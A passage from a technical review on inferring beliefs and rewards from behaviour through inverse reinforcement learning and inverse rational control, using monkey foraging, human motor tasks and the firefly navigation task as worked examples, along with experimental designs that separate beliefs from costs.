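The bracket is a shaping term that doesn't change the optimal policy of an agent that discounts by γ′, but the last term is a real reward for reaching states with a high *h*. If *h* is 10 for a full box and 0 for an empty one, and the discount factors are 0.90 and 0.85, the last term is worth up to 0.5, which is more than the cost of a press. The error has no upper limit because *h* can be arbitrarily large.

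Inverse rational control has only three reward parameters, so it cannot represent a large *h*, and this limits the size of its errors. The wrong discount factor must then distort the remaining parameters.

One response is to learn the agent's decision process from data instead of assuming it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this on simulated agents that moved through small mazes with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some agents planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or had a mistaken internal model of how often their moves would go astray. Each type also had a version that chose its actions by softmax.

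The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's choices. To score the inferred rewards, they calculated what percentage of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing them. They also moved the walls while keeping the rewards the same, and checked how often each method predicted the agent's moves.

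| Method | Score, average of 12 agents | Score, perfect agent | Moves predicted in new mazes, perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect planners | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network trained on softmax planners | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network learns the agent's planning from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network starts as a perfect planner, then learns planning and rewards together | 86% | 89% | 64% |
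| Network starts at random, then learns planning and rewards together | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no network | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but only when the researchers supplied known rewards for some tasks or started by assuming that the agent was nearly perfect. Without either, the inferred rewards were useless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

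When its assumptions about the agent were correct, as with the perfect agent, the exact algorithm scored 98%, about ten points more than any learned planner. It also scored 98% with agents that misjudged how often their moves would fail, as long as they chose without noise. But when the perfect planner chose by softmax, the algorithm's score fell to 9%, while learned planners stayed around 91%. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of human biases. Inverse rational control is one such compromise, since the experimenter specifies the model's structure and estimates its parameters.

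A known bias can even make rewards easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever side has the larger reward, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the choice. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk, but the observer can infer which reward is larger only if they know the person is an optimist.

Another response is to report every answer the data allow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) starts from several imperfect agents, each with a stated limit on how much reward it loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps every reward function under which all the agents stay within their limits, so adding agents can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues also prove that two standard methods that return a single reward function,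 one based on softmax-like choice and one on ranking the agents, can keep a fixed error in cases where the set becomes arbitrarily accurate.

To apply this to monkeys, an experimenter would have to assume that the animals share the same rewards, and would have to know how far each one falls short of optimal behavior. The method also assumes that the dynamics are known. The idea of reporting a set of answers still applies, though, because a ridge is a set of answers that fit the behavior almost equally well.

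### Reporting a fit

A careful report gives at least the correlations between the parameters' errors as well as their individual error bars, and names the combinations of parameters that the data determine well. In the monkey example, after 1,000 choices, the standard error is 0.014 for the difference between the cost and the rate, and 0.059 for their sum. Correlations matter more as models gain parameters. For example, *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* estimates a person's uncertainty about a moving target and about the cursor, the cost of control, the variability of movement, and how the person's internal model differs from the experiment.

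The experimenter should also refit the data with other reward functions and show whether the estimated beliefs change as much as they did in the force-reproduction task. The alternatives should include simple rules that involve no beliefs about rates. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, the monkeys divided their choices between boxes roughly in proportion to the rewards, a pattern known as matching. A simulated agent that switches boxes after a certain number of unrewarded presses also produces matching.

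A flexible model, such as the one by Nicoletti and Celani that exactly reproduced the behavior of simulated agents, can serve as a benchmark. If it predicts a monkey's choices much better than inverse rational control does, the model family that inverse rational control assumes is probably missing something.

The third check is to predict behavior in a new condition without refitting. Failure counts against the fitted model, but success is weaker evidence for it, because a model can predict well with the wrong rewards. In the mazes of Shah and colleagues, the randomly initialized network predicted the most moves correctly but inferred the worst rewards. Several moves are often equally good, though, which makes the prediction accuracies hard to interpret. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) also separates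 prediction from identification for a class of control problems, where an inferred objective can predict an agent's actions in unobserved states even when the data do not determine the true objective.

Before running a test, the experimenter should calculate what different points along the ridge predict and choose a condition in which the predictions differ. Suppose the experimenter switches off the light and leaves the box shut for a long time, and that two monkeys both know the true disappearance rate. A monkey that assumes an appearance rate of 0.15 will end up 75% sure of food, and one that assumes a rate of 0.20 will end up 80% sure. If the cost of pressing is 0.30 for the first monkey and 0.35 for the second, each will press 90% of the time when given one chance, so this test could not distinguish the two fits.

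## Experiments that separate beliefs from rewards

The hopeful monkey and the greedy monkey press a closed box equally often, and changing the portion doesn't tell them apart. An experimenter can separate them by adding two boxes with transparent lids, one empty and one full. The monkey can press once at each box, and a press still subtracts 0.3 from its reward.

Under the softmax, the log-odds of pressing (the natural logarithm of the odds that the monkey presses) equal the net value of a press divided by the temperature. For the three boxes they are

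$$L_{\text{empty}} = \frac{-c}{\tau}, \qquad L_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{b\,r-c}{\tau}, \qquad L_{\text{full}} = \frac{r-c}{\tau}$$

Subtracting the first from each of the others removes the cost of pressing. Dividing one difference by the other then removes the value of food and the temperature:

$$b = \frac{L_{\text{hidden}} - L_{\text{empty}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{empty}}}$$

The hopeful monkey presses the empty, hidden and full boxes with probabilities of about 0.18, 0.73 and 0.97, which correspond to log-odds of −1.5, 1.0 and 3.5. Its belief is therefore 2.5/5, or 0.5. The greedy monkey has log-odds of −1.5, 1.0 and 8.5, so its belief is 2.5/10, or 0.25.

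The greedy monkey wants food so much that it skips pressing the full box only about once in 4,900 chances. In a short experiment it would press every time, so the experimenter could only set an upper limit on its belief. Halving the portion solves this problem.

| Portion | Monkey | Presses, empty box | Presses, hidden box | Presses, full box | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Hopeful | 18% | 73% | 97% | 0.50 |
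| Usual | Greedy | 18% | 73% | 99.98% | 0.25 |
| Half | Hopeful | 18% | 44% | 73% | 0.50 |
| Half | Greedy | 18% | 44% | 97% | 0.25 |

With the half portion and 100 choices at each box, the standard error of the estimated belief is about 0.11 for the hopeful monkey and 0.06 for the greedy one. Their beliefs differ by 0.25, only about twice the standard error of the difference, so a careful experimenter would collect several hundred choices at each box.

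### What the three boxes take for granted

The calculation assumes that the monkey's belief is the only thing that differs between the boxes. Modest violations cause noticeable errors. If the hopeful monkey chose more erratically when it couldn't see inside, with a temperature of 0.3 at the hidden box and 0.2 at the others, the experimenter would estimate its belief as 0.43. If seeing the food made it a fifth more attractive, the estimate would be 0.42. If the pleasure of finding out what was in the hidden box was worth a tenth of a meal to the monkey, the estimate would be 0.60.

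The design also assumes that the monkey doesn't need to plan ahead. If it could come back to the full box later, it would lose little by waiting, and the log-odds of its choices would no longer measure only the value of food.

A transparent lid shows the monkey whether the box holds food, but not necessarily whether the food is good. If the greedy monkey that thinks half of the food is spoiled can't tell good food from bad by looking, it expects a visibly full box to be worth half of 2, which is 1, so it presses as often as the hopeful monkey. The formula gives 0.5 for both. This correctly estimates how likely each monkey thinks it is that the box holds food, but it doesn't show that one of them expects half the food to be bad. To detect that, the experimenter would have to show the monkey food that it knows is good.

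The experimenter must also be able to put the subject in each state and make the state obvious. This is easy with food and a box, but it would not have been possible with the man in Aumann's letter, because nobody could show him what a prize is worth to him both if his wife survives and if she dies.

Finally, the formula assumes that the value of a gamble rises in proportion to the probability of winning. People often act as though small probabilities were larger than they are. For such a person, the formula gives the weight they place on the chance of food, which may differ from the probability they would state. An experimenter can check for this distortion by adding boxes whose odds the subject knows.

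### Fixing the errors or the reward

Researchers have more often fixed one of the unknowns and estimated another. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert controlled the errors that people experienced in a movement task, making their distribution skewed. They inferred the loss function, which describes how much people minded errors of different sizes, from how people's average performance changed with the skew.

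When a person's errors are skewed, where they aim can reveal how they penalize errors of different sizes. Suppose their shots land 1 cm to the left of where they aim three-quarters of the time, and 3 cm to the right otherwise, so the average error is zero. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the error, the best aim is straight at the target, although no shot will hit it. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, the best aim is 1 cm to the right, and three-quarters of the shots will hit the target. If the penalty rises with the error to the power 1.5, the best aim is 0.6 cm to the right.

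Körding and Wolpert found that the penalty people assign to an error rises roughly with its square when the error is small, but more slowly when it is large. An occasional large error therefore matters less to people than a quadratic penalty implies.

The experiment's weak point is that the person may have the wrong beliefs about the errors. Someone with a quadratic penalty who thinks the 3 cm misses happen 10% of the time, when they really happen 25% of the time, will also aim 0.6 cm to the right. Controlling the error statistics determines the person's beliefs only if the person has learned those statistics, and rare events are the hardest to learn.

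Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, used a similar skew in a reaching task. They shifted a cursor sideways from the hand's true position by varying amounts, so that the average shift differed from the most common one. Participants who received visual feedback on their errors corrected for the average shift, while those who learned only whether they had hit the target corrected for the most common shift. Participants who received both kinds of feedback still corrected for the average, and so kept missing the target even though hits earned them money. An analyst who took the payment as these participants' reward would have misunderstood their goal.

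*People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* reanalyzes several published experiments to infer people's cost functions from their behavior. The best description was always an asymmetrical cost rather than a quadratic one, and it usually included a cost for the effort of moving. People's priors mostly matched the true distribution of the stimuli, which supports the common assumption that trained participants know the statistics of a task. The analysis had identifiability problems, however, so part of this agreement may depend on how the method attributes behavior to the prior or the cost.

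The opposite approach is to treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust discuss professional tennis servers, whose reward can be assumed to be winning the point. A server chooses whether to serve wide, at the receiver's body or down the middle, and the best choice then depends only on how likely each serve is to win the point. Rust, Axel Anderson and others calculated that most elite servers could win more of their service games by choosing directions differently. If winning is all they want, they must be misjudging their chances or failing to act on what they know.

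We can know the reward without knowing the temperature, and the beliefs we infer depend on both. If a server chooses by softmax and serves wide 60% of the time and down the middle 40%, the server believes that serving wide wins 2 more points in 100 than serving down the middle at a temperature of 0.05, and 8 more at 0.2. Servers may also save energy for later games. Receivers prepare better for wide serves when a server uses them more often, so past results don't show exactly what the server should expect from a different mixture.

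### Telling people what to aim for

An experimenter can instruct people to pursue a goal and check whether the analysis recovers it. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* uses this check before drawing conclusions about animals. Subjects move one hand sideways to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for six seconds. If *x* is the position of the cursor and *p* that of the hand, the cursor's speed is

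$$\dot{x} = \lambda\,(x + p)$$

The cursor stays still when the hand is equally far from the center on the opposite side, and any mismatch grows. If λ is 3 per second, the cursor starts 2 cm to the right, and the hand stays 1 cm to the left, then the cursor passes a boundary at 10 cm after about 0.7 seconds. The experimenters raised λ until the subject could no longer control the cursor. As the task got harder, success rates fell similarly in people and the two monkeys, and both corrected the cursor faster and more precisely.

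A subject can succeed by keeping the cursor near the center, or by keeping it still wherever it happens to be. The researchers simulated both goals with a controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and effort:

$$J = \sum_t \left( x_t^{\top} Q\, x_t + u_t^{\top} U u_t \right)$$

Here *x* lists the position, speed and acceleration of both hand and cursor, and *u* is the motor command. The matrix *Q* sets how heavily each deviation is penalized, so changing the goal means changing *Q*. When *Q* penalizes position error, the simulated subject makes the cursor swing back and forth around the center, whereas when it penalizes speed, the subject lets the cursor drift slowly or rest off to one side.

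These patterns identified the goals of people instructed to pursue one or the other. The researchers then used the same patterns to infer the monkeys' goals. The first six human subjects were not given a goal and were asked only to do their best.

This validation is valuable because the answer did not come from a simulation, but it is narrow. The analysis considers only two goals, so a subject with a third would still receive one of those two labels or an ambiguous result. The simulated controller knows how the cursor behaves, and the instructed people presumably saw the screen about equally well. A monkey that wants the cursor in the center but has a poor sense of where the center is might also let it drift, and would then look as if it cares only about speed.

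### Checking perception separately

In continuous psychophysics, a person follows a randomly moving target with a cursor and produces data the whole time, instead of one answer per trial. A person who lags behind the target may see it poorly, dislike moving the cursor, or believe that the target moves less than it does. Experimenters can help separate these explanations by using a different task to measure how well the person sees.

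In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (2022), Dominik Straub and Constantin Rothkopf jointly estimated people's perceptual uncertainty, movement variability, movement costs and beliefs about the target they were tracking. Earlier analyses of tracking ignored movement variability, which made people's perception look worse than it did in conventional experiments with the same kind of stimulus. By including these factors in their model, they recovered the conventional thresholds from published data.

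The agreement supports the perceptual estimates. The estimated cost of moving and the estimated beliefs about the target have no independent check, though an error in either would probably have made the perceptual estimates wrong too.

### Carrying beliefs into a new task

In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argue that researchers rely too heavily on comparisons with ideal performance. They show that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian calculation can combine visual cues almost optimally, so near-optimal performance is necessary but weak evidence of Bayesian calculation. They propose testing transfer. A subject that combines a prior with a cost function should be able to combine a prior learned in one setting with a cost function learned in another, without practicing the combination.

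The foraging monkey can illustrate a transfer test. At a green box, food is 20% likely and a press costs 0.3, so a monkey that understands the light should press only when the light shows a 3 or a 4. At a yellow box, food is 60% likely and the button is stiffer, so a press costs 0.5, and the monkey should press at a 2, 3 or 4. The experimenter then puts the stiff button on the green box. A monkey that has learned separate beliefs and costs should now press there only at a 4, a rule it has never practiced. A monkey that has learned only which light colors are worth a press at each box will keep pressing at a 3 until the wasted effort changes its habit.

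Immediate success would show that the monkey keeps its beliefs separate from its costs, as inverse rational control assumes. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the monkey may not have connected the stiff button with the cost it learned at the other box, and any slow learner would need time to adjust.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, tested whether the same beliefs guide two different tasks. They showed ten people computer-generated faces that varied along two dimensions of facial shape. The participants picked the more familiar of two faces in one task and the odd one out of three in the other.

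The unknown is the person's prior over faces, the probability they assign to each combination of the two dimensions. Houlsby and colleagues let this prior take almost any shape and estimated it separately from each task, along with the noise and bias in the person's perception and choices. The familiarity task is simple to model because the person prefers the face with the higher prior probability.

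The odd-one-out task depends on the map less directly. In 90% of trials, the three faces were equally far apart in shape, so no face stood out by shape alone. The modeled person judges which two faces are noisy views of the same face. Any two could be noisy views of one face or of two different faces. The second explanation requires two draws from the map, so it is more plausible where faces are common. People should therefore make finer distinctions among the kinds of faces they expect to meet.

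The maps differed greatly between people but were similar across tasks for the same person. A map estimated from either task predicted choices in the other well above chance, and a map from the familiarity task predicted odd-one-out choices as accurately as a map from the odd-one-out task itself. A rule that picked the most or least familiar face as the odd one out was much less accurate, so the two tasks required using the map differently. A standard machine-learning classifier, which learned each person's responses without modeling a prior, was somewhat less accurate within a task and could not make predictions across tasks.

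The agreement between the tasks' maps is evidence about beliefs because an error in the decision rule assumed for one task would have distorted only that task's map. By contrast, only one task constrained the estimated prior of the person who reproduced a force. Houlsby and colleagues also simulated people who perceive the space of faces in a strongly distorted way. Their method then produced maps that disagreed between tasks, so a hidden distortion is unlikely to explain the agreement in the real data.

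Participants gave the same answer to a repeated question only 76% of the time in the familiarity task and 62% in the other. The maps from the two tasks agreed best for the most consistent participants. The researchers also never varied the consequences of a mistake. For both tasks, the model assumes that people try to pick the most probable answer, apart from noise and bias, so agreement between the tasks cannot test this assumption.

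### Pairs that call for the same behavior

The pessimist who hardly minds pressing and the optimist who hates it both press only when the light shows a 3 or a 4. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, use the word "metamers" for different pairs of prior and cost function that lead to the same behavior, borrowing it from color science, where it means different mixtures of light that look identical. Sohn and Jazayeri use this ambiguity as a test by switching people from one pair to another.

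Suppose the pessimist's box has food 20% of the time and a press costs 0.3, while the optimist's has food 70% of the time and a press costs 0.8. If the experimenter switches from the first setup to the second without warning, a monkey that has learned the rule by trial and error has no reason to change it.

A monkey with separate beliefs and costs may update them at different speeds. It will probably notice the stiffer button at once but need many meals to discover that food is more common. Until it does, it will think that even the reddest light means only a 56% chance of food, which is too low for a press that costs 0.8, and it will stop pressing. If it instead learned about the food first, it would press at every color. In either case, it will depart from the best rule for a while, then return to it.

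Sohn and Jazayeri applied their test to two experiments that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. The results supported the Bayesian strategy when people estimated time intervals, but not when they adapted their movements to a rotated view of their hand. An experimenter could still have fitted a prior and a cost function to well-practiced behavior in the second experiment. The fit might have been excellent even though people were probably not using that prior.

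The test shows whether a subject uses separate beliefs and costs, but it does not directly measure them. A change in the payoffs can also change the behavior of a subject that works by trial and error. If a few presses at a higher cost have recently gone unrewarded, the monkey may press less for a while even if it never thought about probabilities.

### Changing how the world works

The hungry monkey and the tidy monkey act identically when food comes and goes at one pair of rates but differently at another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much such comparisons can reveal about rewards. They assume that the analyst knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature, and that the agent follows a softmax policy because it is rewarded for varying its actions. For one environment, the only rewards that fit a policy are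 the logarithmic ones and their shaped versions, and the number −*h*(*s*) from the shaping term is the value the agent places on being in state *s*. The behavior does not directly reveal these values.

Now suppose the analyst watches the same agent in a second environment. The rewards must fit both policies, each with its own state values, which gives one equation for every state and action. If the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this.

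For the box with a transparent lid, the sum of the appearance and disappearance rates must differ between the two environments to separate the hungry monkey from the tidy one. With the original rates of 0.15 and 0.05, pressing a full box lowers the chance that it is full at the next step from 95% to 15%. If the experimenter swaps the two rates, a press lowers that chance from 85% to 5%. The drop is still 80 points, so the tidy monkey still behaves exactly like the hungry one. Changing both rates to 0.5 removes the drop, and the two monkeys then behave differently.

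Cao and colleagues show that two different discount factors can also be enough, even with the same dynamics. An experimenter can't adjust an animal's patience directly, but can get the same effect by making the session more likely to end at each step. With the transparent box, this would distinguish the two monkeys if they noticed the change.

These results need an agent that sometimes takes the worse action, because the information comes from how often it takes each action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead considers an experimenter who chooses a sequence of environments for an agent that always takes the best action. Each observed policy adds linear constraints on the rewards, and the experimenter keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them. Suppose a perfectly consistent monkey presses a visibly full box only if the portion exceeds some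 threshold between nothing and a full meal. By always offering a portion in the middle of the remaining range, the experimenter can locate the threshold to within a thousandth of a meal in ten trials.

The agent must know the dynamics in both environments, which is a problem for inverse rational control. Suppose the experimenter changes both rates to 0.5 and the hungry monkey doesn't notice. It goes on pressing a full box about 70% of the time, as before. An analyst who assumes that it knows the new rates has to find rewards that explain the same behavior in both environments. Only the logarithmic rewards do, and under them the monkey never plans ahead. The analyst would infer that the immediate reward for pressing a full box exceeds the reward for leaving it by 0.17, when the true difference is 0.70. Because the theorem guarantees a unique answer, the analyst couldn't tell from the fit that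 the answer is wrong.

Estimating the monkey's beliefs about the rates in each environment would avoid this mistake, but every new environment adds unknowns along with its data. The approach works best if new environments add few unknowns, for example if the monkey has time to learn the new rates or if the experimenter models how it learns them. The same problem arises when an experimenter changes the joystick's gain in the firefly task, since the monkey has to discover the new gain as it drives.

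### Varying timing and reliability in moving monkeys

Freely moving animals are harder to control, but some of these manipulations are possible with them too. In *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, Alefantis, Guo, Pitkow and colleagues (2026) let three macaques roam a hexagonal arena with boxes on three of its walls, each with a button, a screen and a juice tube. Juice became available at each box after a random interval and stayed available until the monkey pressed the button. Any press, successful or not, started a new interval. The fast, medium and slow boxes had average intervals of 7, 14 and 21 seconds in the version for which the researchers list them.

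The screen showed a flickering pattern whose average color turned from blue to red as juice became more likely. The researchers could add noise to the pattern to make the color harder to judge without changing the juice.

The experimenters also used two kinds of interval. With exponential intervals, juice is equally likely to arrive at every moment, however long the monkey has waited. An early press then has little effect, because the new interval has the same expected length as the rest of the old one. With gamma intervals, the waits cluster around the average. Five seconds after the last press at the fast box, the chance that juice is available is 51% with exponential intervals and 18% with gamma intervals. If it isn't available in the gamma case, the remaining wait averages 2.6 seconds, while pressing starts a new interval that averages 7 seconds.

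Alefantis and colleagues measured how closely each monkey's pressing followed the quality of the boxes by computing the rank correlation between each box's share of the presses and its speed.

| Monkey | Intervals | Correlation, noisy color | Correlation, clear color |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Exponential | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| M | Exponential | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| D | Exponential | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| V | Gamma | 0.80 | 0.87 |

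All three monkeys favored the faster boxes more strongly when the color was clear. Monkey D's preference with the noisy color was not reliably different from zero. Over sessions of about 15 minutes, monkeys V and M increasingly concentrated on the faster boxes, as expected if they began each session without knowing which box was fast.

Monkey V also adjusted its timing to the gamma intervals. Its median gap between presses at the fast box rose from 1.3 to 10.5 seconds. After pressing the fast box, it immediately pressed it again only 23% of the time, down from 55%.

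The researchers conclude that clear cues matter more when the timing of rewards is predictable, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that cues matter at all. Only monkey V experienced both kinds of interval. With a clearer color, its correlation rose by 0.12 under exponential intervals and by 0.07 under the more predictable gamma intervals. The second rise may be smaller because the correlation was already high. The conclusion depends more on how long the monkey stayed at each box and how early in a session it told the boxes apart.

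The meaning of the color changed along with the intervals. In the exponential version, the color showed how likely juice was, given the box's average rate and the time since the last press. In the gamma version, it showed how much of the actual interval had passed, which is much more informative. Alefantis and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between the versions mix the two changes. A version with gamma intervals and the original kind of color would separate them.

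Varying the reliability of a cue is a good way to isolate beliefs, because a monkey's taste for juice and its dislike of pressing shouldn't depend on how noisy a picture is. Monkey D's weak preference for the fast box became much stronger when the color was clear, so indifference to extra juice can't be the whole explanation for the weak preference.

Alefantis and colleagues didn't vary the amount of juice or the effort of a press, and they didn't fit a model of the monkeys' beliefs and rewards, which they propose as future work. But their gamma version has close equivalents of all three boxes in the simplest design. Just after a press, the monkey knows that the box is empty. When a clear pattern turns fully red, it can be nearly sure that juice is available. When the pattern is noisy, it has to rely on its beliefs. The simple formula wouldn't apply, because these monkeys plan ahead and choose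 among three boxes, but a fitted POMDP could use the same contrasts.

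## What monkeys and people believe when they navigate to a remembered target

In the firefly task, a subject steers with a joystick to a remembered target, using optic flow to judge the distance covered. People who get no feedback usually drive past the target. In *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias*, Lakshminarasimhan, Petsalis and colleagues (2018) asked whether people overshoot because they forget part of the distance they have covered or because they underestimate their speed.

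### Forgetting distance or underestimating speed

Biologists use the term "path integration" for keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. A forgetful driver judges speed correctly, but the running total leaks away during the drive. If the total decays with a time constant *T*, the driver moves at a steady speed *v*, and the target is at distance *D*, the driver stops after

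$$x = -vT\,\ln\!\left(1-\frac{D}{vT}\right)$$

With a time constant of 10 seconds and a speed of 2 meters per second, a driver aiming for a target 4 meters away covers 4.46 meters.

The direction of the error depends on what the driver forgets. The analysis in *Viewpoint oscillation improves the perception of distance travelled in static observers* uses a model by Lappe and colleagues in which the driver keeps track of the distance still to go. After *x* meters, that estimate *D* changes at the rate

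$$\frac{dD}{dx} = -\alpha D - k$$

where α is the leak and *k* is the sensory gain, which is 1 for an ideal observer. If the leak is 0.1 per meter and the gain is 1, the remaining distance shrinks too quickly and the driver stops after 3.36 meters. In this model, a driver overshoots only if the gain is below 1, which means that the driver underestimates the movement.

The rival explanation is a prior for slow speeds. Suppose a driver expects speeds near zero, with a standard deviation of 3 meters per second, and measures speed from optic flow with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then shrinks the estimated speed by 10%. A speed of 2 meters per second feels like 1.8, so the driver covers 4.44 meters, almost exactly as far as the forgetful driver. Changing the speed or the density of the optic flow can distinguish the two explanations. The table gives the distance each driver covers in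 meters, assuming that sparse flow raises the standard deviation of the speed measurement to 1.5.

| Distance to target | Forgetful, 2 m/s | Forgetful, 4 m/s | Slow-speed prior, dense flow | Slow-speed prior, sparse flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 4.46 | 4.21 | 4.44 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 7.13 | 6.50 | 6.67 | 7.50 |

A faster joystick gives the forgetful driver less time to forget, but makes no difference to the driver with the slow-speed prior. Sparse optic flow makes the driver with the slow-speed prior rely more on that prior and go further. It also makes the forgetful driver's stopping distances less consistent, but doesn't change their average.

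Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues used a model of a driver who maximizes expected reward to test whether people's errors came from a prior belief that speeds are slow or from imperfect integration. The slow-speed prior explained the errors better.

Later results from Alefantis and colleagues fit this conclusion. They showed 11 people the optic flow for only the first 0.5 to 1.5 seconds of drives that typically lasted about 2 seconds. People were more accurate when the flow lasted longer, and the participant whose paths are shown in the paper overshot less. A driver with a slow-speed prior should behave this way, but there is no obvious reason why a forgetful driver who judges speed correctly would.

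The joystick experiment is less decisive. Doubling the joystick's gain cut average travel time from 5.89 to 4.48 seconds, and people's average overshoot went from 33% to 27%, which is not a statistically reliable change. If forgetting caused the overshoot, the shorter travel time should have reduced it to about 25%, whereas the simple slow-speed prior predicts no change. The observed 27% lies between the two predictions, and overshoot varied between people by far more than the gap between the predictions.

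### Why the error can reverse

The same people can also stop short of the target on drives of about 10 seconds because they become very uncertain of their position, according to *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022), which cites the 2018 work.

This is a rational response to uncertainty. Suppose the standard deviation of a driver's belief about the distance covered is a fixed fraction *q* of the believed distance *m*. The chance of being inside a small reward zone at distance *D* is then proportional to

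$$\frac{1}{q\,m}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(D-m)^2}{2q^2m^2}\right)$$

Driving further brings the center of the belief closer to the target but also spreads the belief out, so the best place to stop is before the believed distance reaches *D*. If *q* is 0.2, the driver should stop when they believe they have covered 96% of the distance, and if *q* is 0.5, 83%. A driver who also underestimates speed by 10% will actually cover 107% of the distance when *q* is 0.2 and 92% when it is 0.5.

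An experimenter who saw only the second case might wrongly conclude that the driver overestimates speed or dislikes driving. An overshoot is more direct evidence of a mistaken belief than an undershoot is, because a driver who wants to save effort has no reason to go past the target.

### Correcting the belief with feedback

In *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly feedback removes the error. They compared each stopping point with the target and calculated a slope. The slope is 1 for an accurate driver and above 1 for one who overshoots.

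| Five human participants | Slope for distance | Slope for angle |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 1.21 | 1.78 |
| With feedback | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| After feedback stopped | 1.03 | 1.20 |

Performance stabilized in fewer than 50 trials, and most of the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. Three extensively trained monkeys averaged slopes of 0.92 for distance and 0.98 for angle.

The stopping points don't show whether people corrected their estimates of speed or kept the same estimates and learned to stop a sixth sooner. Either way, the trials before the change need a separate fit.

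### Where subjects look

Each drive gives only one stopping point, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tracked subjects' eyes for a more continuous sign of what they believed. As a driver approaches a spot on the ground, the spot moves down and toward the middle of the view. The eyes of both monkeys and people made similar movements after the target had vanished, although neither was rewarded for where they looked. Most of these movements were slow, but occasional jumps brought the eyes about 2.4 degrees closer to where the target would have been.

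To score each subject, the researchers calculated where the eyes would point if they stayed on the center of the invisible target. They then took the square root of the fraction of the variance in actual eye position that this prediction explained. A score of 1 means perfect tracking, and 0 means no relation.

| Tracking score | Monkeys | People |
|---|---|---|
| First half second after the target vanished | 0.73 | 0.71 |
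| Last half second of the drive | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Advantage of accurate over inaccurate drives, near the end | 0.19 | 0.13 |

If the eyes follow the subject's belief about where the target is, tracking should get worse during a drive as the subject becomes less sure of the location. Tracking should also be better when the subject stops in the right place, and it was. But the relation is weak for single drives. The correlation between tracking error and stopping error was 0.14, compared with 0.04 when the researchers shuffled drives whose targets were at similar distances.

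Eyes also follow a moving scene by reflex, which could produce similar movements. To test this, the researchers recorded what each monkey saw during a block of trials, then removed the joystick and played the recording back, with juice at the same moments. The monkeys' tracking score fell from 0.27 to 0.08. This comparison is slightly unfair because the monkeys often didn't look at the target when it appeared in the replay, so the researchers also simulated eyes that started in the right place and then moved as the monkeys' eyes had during the replay. The simulated eyes scored only 0.07. One of the three monkeys showed little difference between driving and watching, and the researchers suggest it may have been doing the task in its head.

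Thinning the triangles on the ground by more than a factor of ten lowered the score only from 0.31 to 0.28, which is not a reliable difference. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues count this as further evidence against a reflex, since a reflex should weaken with the stimulus. But the result fits less well with the idea that gaze measures belief. In the experiments of Alefantis and colleagues, similar thinning raised the scatter in how far monkeys drove from 0.56 to 0.68 meters, so the monkeys' beliefs probably got worse, and their gaze should have gotten worse too if it measures belief.

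In a separate experiment, five people had to keep their eyes on a cross at a fixed point on the screen in half of the trials. On those trials, the correlation between their stopping distance and the target's distance fell from 0.71 to 0.49, and the correlation for angle fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Their average error hardly changed, so holding the eyes still made people less precise without making them consistently drive too far or stop too soon.

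The researchers suggest that keeping the eyes on the goal may make optic flow easier to interpret, or that people may use their eyes as a pointer so that they have less to hold in memory. If the second explanation is right, gaze is part of how a subject maintains the belief, and restricting eye movements will change the belief as well as the measurement.

### What gaze could add to a fitted model

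Gaze is valuable here because an experimenter can interpret it without assuming anything about rewards or effort. The 2020 experiment used only part of this advantage, because it compared gaze with the target's true position after feedback had already made the subjects nearly accurate. Drives before feedback would be a sharper test, because the believed and true positions should then differ.

For example, a person who overshoots by 21% might be driving to a target 4 meters away, with a viewpoint 1 meter above the ground. After 3 meters, the person believes they have covered about 2.5 meters and have 1.5 left. Their eyes should point 45 degrees below the horizon if they follow the target's true position, but only 33 degrees if they follow its believed position.

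Such a test could also show whether a subject stops short to save effort or because of a mistaken belief. A driver saving effort knows the target is still ahead and should look there, while one who overestimates their speed thinks they have reached it and should look down.

### Pushing the driver and changing the joystick

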